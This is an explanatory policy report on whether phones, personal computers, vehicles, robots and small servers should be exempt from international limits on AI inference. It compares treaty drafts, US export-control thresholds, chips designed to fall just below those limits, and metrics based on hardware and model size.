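# Exempting phones, vehicles, robots, personal computers and small servers from limits on AI inference

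## What a limit on AI inference would cover, and why small devices might be left out

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply or a car's next steering command. It follows training, in which a developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, but inference can happen almost anywhere, from a data centre that can answer millions of users at once to a phone that runs a small model for its owner alone. Anyone who drafts an agreement to limit inference must therefore decide which computers are too small for the limit to apply. Lawyers call such a cut-off a de minimis threshold.

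No agreement limiting inference is in force. The closest things to one are a few draft agreements and research on verification, the methods one state could use to check that another is complying. Most of this work concerns training, and some of its numbers do not carry over easily to inference.

### Units of computing power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs each second. A rule set in FLOP limits how much computing someone does over some period, while a rule set in FLOP/s limits how fast they can do it.

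Because the raw numbers are unwieldy, proposals often count in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is close enough to 10¹⁵ for most purposes. It also gives the figure in total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. One H100-equivalent is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. Drafters should be careful not to confuse the two units, because 15,824 trillion FLOP/s is the combined performance of sixteen H100s.

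A rule of thumb converts these speeds into language model output. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a unit of text, around three quarters of an English word) that it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so sixteen H100s, rated at 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total, could in principle process about 80,000 tokens a second. In practice chips run well below their rated speed, often because reading the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. At a tenth of the rated speed, the sixteen chips would still produce about 6,000 words a second.

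### What a limit could restrict

An agreement might cap the total amount of computing, the speed available at any one site, or the use of particular models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how caps would affect AI research, calls the first two FLOP caps and hardware caps. A FLOP cap is a budget that a regulator could renew at regular intervals. A hardware cap restricts what an actor may own and use. In the study's example, a cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s allows five H100s or sixteen older A100s. Metering is a finer-grained budget. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre describes chips that perform a licensed amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, and then need new permission to continue.

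Small devices raise a different problem under each kind of limit. A phone already complies with a cap on speed, so an exemption only spares its owner registration and inspection. Under a cap on total computing, if nobody counts the computing done on exempt phones, the true total will be higher than the official one. An exemption is most awkward under a rule about a particular model, which has no natural lower limit because running one copy on one computer is already a use of the model.

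A speed limit must also specify which computing it counts together. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines an inference compute rate for a series of outputs as the computing that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it. Read literally, though, the definition groups computing by the output it contributes to, not by where the machines are. Ten thousand machines in separate houses would count together if they all contributed to the same answer, but separately if each answered a different question.

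*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or soon. According to the brief, only a small number of companies currently have the computing power and resources for frontier AI. This makes it much easier to check limits on inference in data centres, but it doesn't help with checking phones.

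### Where existing proposals draw the line

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. A cluster exceeds the limit if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are if their owners meet certain conditions, such as not networking them into a larger cluster. A version of the draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) counts only computing capacity. According to a note in that version, 16 is twice the limit described in the book as clearly safe.

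Scher and colleagues base the 16-chip threshold on their proposed training limits, which prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². They calculate that sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but would find the prohibited level impractical. The threshold also reflects practical concerns, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, and smaller clusters are hard to find. If 16 proved too high, the treaty's technical body could lower it, perhaps to eight.

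This reasoning does not carry over to inference, because hardware that needs two years to train a forbidden model can run an existing one on the first day. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts training but lets monitored chips go on running existing models. It leaves out inference controls because these "would require more invasive measures". They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than to verify that an existing one is not performing dangerous tasks. Anyone who uses the figure of 16 for an inference limit therefore needs a separate reason for it.

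Two other proposals set speeds at which regulation begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, lists a licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a strict limit of 10¹⁹ for *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Aguirre puts the corresponding figures at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. His lower figure applies to hardware in a cluster with high-speed connections, which would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. His upper figure is a cap on inference itself. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the two lower figures equal about 100 and 1,000 chips, and the two upper figures about 10,000 and 100,000.

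| Proposal | Regulation begins at | In H100-equivalents | What happens above it | Strict limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | Chips move to a monitored facility | None |
| Miotti and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 | Licensing | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,000 | Regular remote permission | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

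The highest starting point is about sixty times the lowest. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $31,000 a chip, the lowest corresponds to half a million dollars of hardware and the highest to about $31 million. No single phone, car or household robot comes near the lowest, but a server with eight H100s reaches half of it. The hard cases are therefore small servers and large numbers of any of these devices.

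Aguirre also proposes a looser exemption, from the strict liability (liability without proof of fault) that he would impose on developers of the most capable and autonomous systems. To qualify, developers would only need to supply credible estimates showing that they stay at least ten times below the caps. For inference, that means at most 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. The threshold for an exemption evidently depends on the burden it lifts.

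### Reasons for leaving small devices out

Phones and personal computers number in the billions, and the number of sites covered by a limit rises steeply well before the threshold is low enough to include them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about the demand of 10,000 H100s, and of 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the demand of 100 H100s. These figures cover only sites labelled as data centres, so they exclude, for example, a server in the back room of a dental practice.

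Privacy is another reason to exempt small devices, because an inspector checking inference on a phone has to learn something about what its owner does with it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable even if it worked. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance. They write that checking smaller amounts of computing could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even on consumer hardware. They acknowledge that this leaves small-scale deployment of the most advanced models uncovered, but remark that the gap "could be seen as a feature" because it limits government overreach.

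The burden of compliance is another reason to exempt small devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) is a blogger's defence of Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would register and inspect chip factories, buyers of AI chips, and data centres. The post compares this with the American rules on addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies do most of the paperwork and people outside the trade hardly notice. The comparison is fair while few people or companies hold the regulated goods, but it would fail if the rules covered laptops, which is presumably why Plan A leaves them out.

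The margin of error in inspections is the least familiar reason for leaving out small devices, and perhaps the strongest. Inspectors rely on samples and estimates, which, as Baker and colleagues point out, may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. If power meters at a site with 100,000 chips could measure the amount of computing to within one per cent, the operator could still hide the work of 1,000 chips, which is equal to Aguirre's starting threshold. An agreement gains little by inspecting clusters of sixteen chips while that much computing can go undetected at one declared site. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also work less well against small deployments, which need very few employees.

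All four reasons for exempting small devices concern how much checking would cost or how precise it would be. A rule-maker could accept all four and still think that running AI on small devices is dangerous.

### Whether small-scale inference is tolerable

Exempting small devices makes sense only if two things are true besides their being hard to check. The parties must be able to accept what one or a few exempt devices might do. The devices must also be difficult or expensive to combine, or an operator could use many of them to assemble the capacity that the agreement is meant to limit.

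Arguments about training support the second premise less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, an effort no government could keep secret. Part of the difficulty is that chips training a model together must exchange a great deal of data, whereas inference requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference by giving groups of chips outside connections that are too slow for joint training but fast enough for text inference. Pooled devices may therefore be able to run inference over connections too slow for training.

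The main disagreement is over the first premise. In its favour, many of the harms that worry governments, such as flooding a country with disinformation or having AI systems do research around the clock, require a great many copies running at once, and a few devices can run only a few. Scher and colleagues also consider it infeasible to stop people from using open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, once developers have released them. A ban on running such models at home would mainly restrict people willing to obey it. Scher and colleagues also judged, as of August 2025, that existing systems were not obviously capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) substantially nearer.

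Baker and colleagues set small-scale use aside, but with reservations. They write that it is "not clear" that deployment of a frontier model must be large to be dangerous, and they note elsewhere that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military purposes. A person looking for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network might need only a few good answers. Scher and colleagues mention that many AI companies already monitor their users' requests for attempts to get help with biological weapons, but no company sees the requests when the model runs on the user's own machine.

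More recent events have strengthened this objection. Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, out of concern about hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after Anthropic promised further safeguards. Anthropic had kept another model, Mythos, from the public. The post predicts that open-weight models will match both within six to twelve months if trends hold, and developers cannot safeguard a downloadable model in the same way. Even if the forecast is wrong by a year or more, a judgement that 2025 models are harmless is a poor basis for an exemption that people will use with later models.

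Small devices can run more capable AI as both software and hardware improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if nothing interrupts the trend, and they propose restricting research to prevent this. The estimate concerns training, so it does not show how quickly small devices improve at inference, but smaller models that match older, larger ones would let weaker machines reach the same ability. Chips are also improving, so Baker and colleagues decline to define "large-scale" by today's leading chips, because the industrial hardware of one year may be the consumer hardware of a later one.

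How much this weighs against an exemption depends on the limit's purpose. If the parties want to restrain the total amount of AI labour, for example in weapons design or AI research, a few uncounted devices matter little, and the main risk is that someone pools many of them. Quantity is nearly irrelevant if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous model out of use. Scher and Thiergart observe that monitoring every copy of a model requires knowing about all inference, which an exemption for small devices would rule out.

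The solution, where there is one, is to keep the model from reaching exempt devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the parameters inside a closely monitored data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which only chips with built-in verification features can decrypt the parameters, and think it might allow checks even on small deployments. Either would let a drafter exempt phones and laptops without exempting the model. Neither is possible for a model that anyone can already download, so the exemption has to be defensible on the assumption that people will run such models.

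## Setting a threshold by the performance of each device

The simplest way to exempt devices is to set a performance threshold. Any device below it is exempt, regardless of who owns it or what they run on it. Inspectors can test a few samples of each product in a laboratory, so they never need to examine individual people's phones. Choosing which measure of performance to use is hard, because two devices that match on one measure can differ by a factor of ten on another.

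### The candidate measures

FLOP/s is the most familiar measure, but a figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Many chips also offer sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised figure again. Nvidia can therefore truthfully advertise the same H100 at 989 trillion operations a second (16 bits, no sparsity) or 3,958 trillion (8 bits, with sparsity).

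TPP removes most of this ambiguity, because 989 trillion operations at 16 bits score the same as twice as many at 8 bits. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an export control rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, defines the measure. The score ignores sparsity, adds up every processing unit on the chip and, where formats give different results, uses the highest. It is based on the manufacturer's claimed theoretical peak, so a slow program or a hot room doesn't change it.

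Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A limit on density stops a manufacturer from evading a TPP limit by dividing a large chip into several small ones, since each piece has the same density as the whole. Density is a poor measure for an exemption, because it captures how advanced a chip is rather than how much it can do. A phone processor with 400 TPP on 100 square millimetres has a density of 4, which is higher than one of the American thresholds. An exemption can deal with divided chips more simply by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a device.

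Memory size determines which models a device can hold, and memory bandwidth largely determines how fast it can run them. Measured tokens per second is closest to what a limit on inference is meant to restrict. But the result depends on the model, the number format, the software and the number of simultaneous conversations, so an agreement would have to name a reference model and a test procedure. A software update could then put a device over the threshold years after its owner bought it. These problems make measured speed a poor basis for a legal definition, though it is a good way to check manufacturers' claims.

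### Why arithmetic speed alone misleads

To write one token, a chip must read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. In a single conversation the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a simple upper limit:

**tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of model weights read per token**

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. A recent high-end phone reads about 80 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 20 times a second and write at most 20 tokens in that time. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reads 1,792 gigabytes a second and can write at most 448 tokens a second. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second and can write at most about 840 tokens a second. At that rate, the H100 uses less than 2 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed.

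Data-centre operators use the idle capacity by serving many people at once. The chip reads each parameter and applies it to the next token of every conversation in progress, so one pass through memory produces dozens of tokens instead of one. The number of conversations depends on spare memory, because each needs its own store of intermediate results, which the chip also has to read. For a model of this size, half a gigabyte is a reasonable allowance for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. When memory is full, the chip reads all of it each time it adds one token to every conversation.

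| | Phone | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory available to the model | 8 GB (of 12) | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| One conversation, tokens per second | 20 | 448 | 840 |
| Conversations that fit at once | 8 | 56 | 152 |
| All conversations together, tokens per second | 80 | 3,100 | 6,400 |

Real systems fall short of these ceilings, but the figures still show what H100-equivalents leave out. The phone has about a fortieth of an H100's arithmetic speed, but when it runs a single conversation with its owner, it generates less than a three-hundredth as much text as a busy H100. Counting phones by arithmetic speed therefore overstates what ordinary owners do with them. The count is more accurate for an operator who collects phones and runs several conversations on each.

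With a small model, the gaming card delivers about half the output of an H100, whether it serves one person or as many as its memory allows. It falls further behind with larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 35 gigabytes, which fits on an H100 but not on the card.

The worst mismatch is in a data-centre chip, the H20, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory (96 gigabytes) and more bandwidth (about 4,000 gigabytes a second). By the same calculation, it can write 1,000 tokens a second for one user and about 7,700 when full, more than the H100 in both cases. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, the H100's successor. That is about right for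 arithmetic, but the H200 has only a fifth more bandwidth.

A threshold on any single measure, including memory bandwidth, leaves out machines that are strong on another. A chip reads a prompt many tokens at a time, so arithmetic speed matters more for a system that reads long documents and writes short answers. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, but the chip reads only 2.5 gigabytes for each token. A desktop machine with plenty of slow memory could run it at up to 100 tokens a second, while an RTX 5090 could not fit it in memory.

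### What current devices can do

The table below converts manufacturers' figures to a common basis. The figures for the gaming card come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, and those for a single H200 from its *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Phone makers seldom publish all these numbers, so the phone row is an estimate for a high-end 2025 model. The last two columns compare each device with one H100, first by TPP (the usual measure of H100-equivalents) and then by bandwidth.

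| Device | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) and format | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | H100s by TPP | H100s by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, high-end | about 50; 8-bit | 400 | 12 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 126; 8-bit | 1,000 | up to 128 | 256 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gaming card, Nvidia RTX 5090 | 3,352; 4-bit, sparse | 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
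| Desktop AI computer, Nvidia DGX Spark | 1,000; 4-bit, sparse | 2,000 | 128 | 273 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Vehicle computer, Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor | 2,000; 4-bit, assumed sparse | 4,000 | 64 | 273 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Robot computer, Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor | 2,070; 4-bit, sparse | 4,100 | 128 | 273 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Server with eight H200s | 7,916; 16-bit | 126,700 | 1,128 | 38,400 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Server with eight B200s | 72,000; 8-bit, sparse | 288,000 | 1,440 | 64,000 | 18.2 | 19.1 |
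| *For comparison:* one H20 | 148; 16-bit | 2,400 | 96 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

To convert an advertised figure to TPP, one halves it if it includes sparsity and then multiplies by the number of bits. For the RTX 5090 this gives 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704. Someone who assumed that the advertised figure meant ordinary 8-bit operations would get 26,816 and conclude that a gaming card outperforms an H100. The same confusion affects comparisons between generations. Nvidia advertised the older RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion operations, using 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so the newer card appears two and a half times as fast, although its TPP is only about a quarter higher.

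The vehicle row assumes that Nvidia's figure includes sparsity, as its figure for the closely related robot computer does. If the figure excludes sparsity, the TPP would double to 8,000 and the car would have more arithmetic speed than the gaming card. An agreement should therefore require manufacturers to declare the format and not let them convert their own marketing figures.

In the table, the robot and vehicle computers have a quarter of an H100's arithmetic speed but only a twelfth of its bandwidth. Their designers favored arithmetic because much of the computing in a car or robot is for interpreting camera images, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte read. These computers run a chatbot no faster than the desktop machine does. A server with eight B200s, which are newer than the H100, exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues propose.

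### The limits in US export controls

American export controls are the best working precedent for a performance threshold, because the agency has had to write exact numbers and chip companies have had every incentive to test them. The purpose differs: these rules decide which chips need a licence for export, not which ones an owner may run. The first version, in October 2022, combined arithmetic speed with the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower connections. A year later the agency replaced connection speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reduced the old four-part test to two paragraphs, whose numbers are still in force:

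| Paragraph of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that meets any row needs a licence for some destinations, and paragraph a covers more destinations than the other paragraph. An H100, at 15,824 TPP, has more than three times the first limit. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs if they stay below 4,800 TPP, so that is the only limit a consumer product faces. In November 2026 the agency issued new controls on remote access to chips, but these leave the technical limits unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new controls add a separate limit of 12 million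 TPP on what linked data centres may provide to certain foreign companies, or about 750 H100s by the estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, at roughly 5,300 and 6,700 TPP, exceed the consumer limit. The 2025 rule text makes such cards eligible for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter informs the agency in advance, but neither card is officially on sale in China, according to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*. SlashGear lists power draw among the thresholds the cards exceed, but the rule text does not limit power draw.

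For most of this period, a chip's memory bandwidth did not count towards the export limits. This benefited the H20, whose strength is inference. *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, called for a new rule to strengthen controls on inference chips. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 by telling Nvidia that the exports violated a rule on supercomputers. Around the same time, Intel told Chinese customers that its chips would need a licence if they reached 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output, or 1,700 of both together. The Sun Malaysia reported this in *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, citing the Financial Times. By August four measures were already in use, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025): TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

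The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule for H200-class chips, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. A chip bound for China or Macau gets case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of refusal, only if it has less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of total memory bandwidth. The H200 has 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has 20,800 and 6,000, which puts it within 1 per cent of the TPP limit. The rule names both chips as examples, so the agency probably set the limits to fit existing products. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) notes that the H100 and several other AMD chips also qualify.

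Two features of this rule would be useful in an exemption. First, it counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips as memory bandwidth, wherever those chips sit, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rule by moving memory to another part of the board. Second, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory before export, and may do so by testing samples from each batch.

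### Chips designed to fall just below a limit

Chip companies design products to fall just under each published limit. Nvidia sold the 4090D in China after the agency blocked the RTX 4090, and the 5090D after it blocked the 5090. Tom's Hardware gives the 5090D's advertised speed as 2,375 trillion operations a second, which converts by the same method as before to 4,750 TPP, 1 per cent below the limit.

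| Product | Limit | Product's value | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | 4,800 TPP | about 4,710 | 2% |
| RTX 5090D | 4,800 TPP | 4,750 | 1% |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP | about 2,370 | 1% |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 1,400 GB/s (as reported for Intel) | 1,344 | 4% |

The history of the 5090D shows what a second measure adds. The first version lost 29 per cent of the 5090's advertised AI speed but kept all of its memory and bandwidth, so by the formula above it could write text for one user just as fast as the banned card. The V2 of August 2025 has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second instead of 1,792. That is just below the 1,400 figure Intel received, though it is unclear whether Nvidia had received it too. Only this second redesign reduced how fast the card can run a chatbot. Yet Tom's Hardware lists the same general computing speed for all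 three cards, and the V2 costs as much as the first 5090D.

Thresholds can still work. Nvidia did reduce the performance of its products, and a card at 4,750 TPP is weaker than one at 6,700. A drafter should assume that the best-selling exempt device will sit about 1 per cent below the threshold, and set the threshold where such a device would be acceptable. A threshold fails when it measures the wrong thing, as with the H20, whose designers gave up arithmetic speed that inference hardly needs.

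Regulators have tried two further defences. According to Mondaq, the 2023 rules created a "gray zone" in which companies must notify the agency before exporting certain chips just below the density limit. An inference agreement could likewise require manufacturers to register any product within, say, 20 per cent of the threshold, which would burden a few companies but not the people who own the devices. The January 2026 rule accepts only chips that were already on sale in the United States, and ties exports to American sales. According to Tom's Hardware, this effectively rules out versions made only for China. This approach would be hard to apply to a worldwide exemption, because a manufacturer could sell the lower-performance product everywhere.

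### Three cut-offs tested against the devices

Suppose an agreement aims to exempt the phones, computers, cars and robots of ordinary owners, but to limit machines that could serve many strangers at once. A threshold is then wrong if it exempts one of those machines or limits an ordinary owner's device.

| Cut-off for one device | Exempts | Wrongly exempts | Wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (253,000 TPP) | Everything in the table except the eight-B200 server | Eight-H200 server; 106 linked H20s | Nothing in the table |
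| 4,800 TPP | Phone, laptop, desktop AI computer, car, robot | A machine with two H20s | RTX 5090; a car with two Thor chips |
| 10,000 TPP, 2,000 GB/s and 128 GB, all three | Every consumer device in the table | A workstation with one RTX PRO 6000 | A desktop with 512 GB of memory; a PC with two RTX 5090s |

The first cut-off, 16 H100-equivalents, is the one Scher and colleagues propose for training, and it is very generous for inference. A server with eight H200s is exempt, although it could handle more than 2,000 conversations at once with the 8-billion-parameter model. If the limit applies only to arithmetic performance, as in the version of the draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an operator could also link 106 H20s, which together have the memory bandwidth of about 127 H100s. The fuller draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes reduces that to 13 H20s, so a rule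 that uses this cut-off for inference should keep the memory limit. That limit also applies to a server with eight MI325Xs, which has 2,048 gigabytes of memory but only 10.5 H100-equivalents of arithmetic performance.

Lowering the threshold to 4,800 TPP would solve the problem of servers, but it would also cover some household devices. Gamers with an RTX 5090 would have to register, and so might the owner of a car with two Thor chips, which total 8,000 TPP. A machine with two H20s would still be exempt, at about 4,740 TPP, though it generates text faster than two H100s. The export rules have the same gap. Their lower limits for data-centre chips apply to each chip separately, and the H20 falls just under them, so the government restricted it through the rule on supercomputers.

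The third cut-off exempts a device only if it is within the limits on arithmetic, bandwidth and memory. It exempts the gaming card and the two-chip car but covers even one H20, whose bandwidth exceeds the limit. It also covers some home computers, such as Apple's Mac Studio, sold in 2025 with up to 512 gigabytes of memory and 819 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, which exceeds only the memory limit. Whether that is a mistake depends on the agreement's purpose, because such a machine has one user but can hold some of the largest open-weight models.

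The harder error to correct is the exemption of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with about 8,000 TPP, 96 gigabytes of memory and 1,792 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. It has more memory than an H100 and reads it about half as fast, so one card could serve a small business and its customers. Changing the three limits to exclude it would also exclude a device the drafter wants to exempt. The limits must be at least 8,000 TPP to exempt the two-chip car, 1,792 gigabytes a second to exempt the gaming card, and 128 gigabytes to exempt the laptop, and the professional card fits within all three.

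Multiplying memory by bandwidth separates consumer devices from the others better, because no consumer device in the table has a lot of both. The laptop scores about 33,000, the gaming card 57,000 and the two-chip car 70,000, against 172,000 for the professional card, 268,000 for an H100 and 384,000 for an H20. A threshold of 100,000 would exempt the first three and cover the other three, as intended, but it would also cover the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. The measure is untested, and because it ignores arithmetic speed, a drafter would need to keep a TPP limit as well. It also applies to each device separately, so a warehouse could hold a thousand exempt RTX 5090s, which together would have the arithmetic speed of more than 400 H100s.

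## Exempting by the size of the model

An agreement could exempt small models instead of rating the hardware, and let people run those models on whatever they own. This suits an agreement aimed at dangerous models better than one aimed at the total amount of AI labour, because a data centre full of H100s could run a small model for millions of people and remain exempt. An agreement that exempts small models would therefore still need some limit on hardware.

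A small model could mean one with few parameters, one that takes up little memory, one that took little computing to train, or one that does badly on tests. A model is often small by one of these definitions but not by another.

### Number of parameters

Parameters are easy to count for anyone who has the file. But the count is a poor guide to ability, because developers keep getting more out of the same number. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) compares two models on a test of grade-school mathematics. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15 per cent in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93 per cent in May 2026. That test is now too easy to separate good models, but harder ones show the same trend. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a score of 10 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and gave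 its successor, Gemma 4 31B, a score of 39. (The B in such names stands for billions of parameters.)

Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill without growing. Figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, show the effect on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on outputs from its much larger R1, and that model scored 62 per cent. DeepSeek later did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 61 per cent. Ten months earlier, Llama 3.1 8B had scored 26 per cent, about what guessing would give.

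A drafter must also decide which parameters to count. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so it has far more total parameters than active ones. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. A rule that counted active parameters would treat it as only slightly larger than a model for a gaming card. Counting total parameters can instead overstate a model's capability. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, scores no higher than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family that uses all of its parameters for every token.

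Some newer designs further weaken the link between parameters and computing. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, passes each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computing without adding parameters. The Russian article *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) ("20 GB and a laptop") reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active, or the equivalent of 5.4 billion when the repeated passes are included.

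### Memory occupied

A limit on memory is more clearly connected to devices, since a model that does not fit in a device's memory runs slowly or not at all. But the same model can take up very different amounts of memory. Developers usually train with 16-bit weights. Anyone with the model file can then quantize it, which stores the weights in fewer bits, often 4, and somewhat reduces quality.

Epoch AI's method for finding the largest model that fits on a gaming card shows how much this matters. The card must hold the weights, a store of intermediate results for the conversation, and some working space:

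**memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversation store + overhead**

Epoch AI sets aside about 7.1 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 for overhead, which leaves 22.8 for the model's weights. At 16 bits, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the card can hold a model with about 11 billion parameters. At 4 bits, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, because the format includes some extra data. The card can then hold about 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion.

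Longer conversations also leave less memory for the model's weights. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates take up about 16 gigabytes of memory. That leaves less than 14 gigabytes for the weights, enough for about 25 billion parameters, though some techniques reduce the memory the tokens need.

Suppose an agreement exempts models whose weights take up less than 16 gigabytes. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 15 at 4 bits, so its developer could publish a file too large to be exempt, and any user could convert it into one that is exempt. The agreement could measure every model at the same precision, for example by counting each parameter as 2 bytes, but this would be equivalent to limiting the number of parameters.

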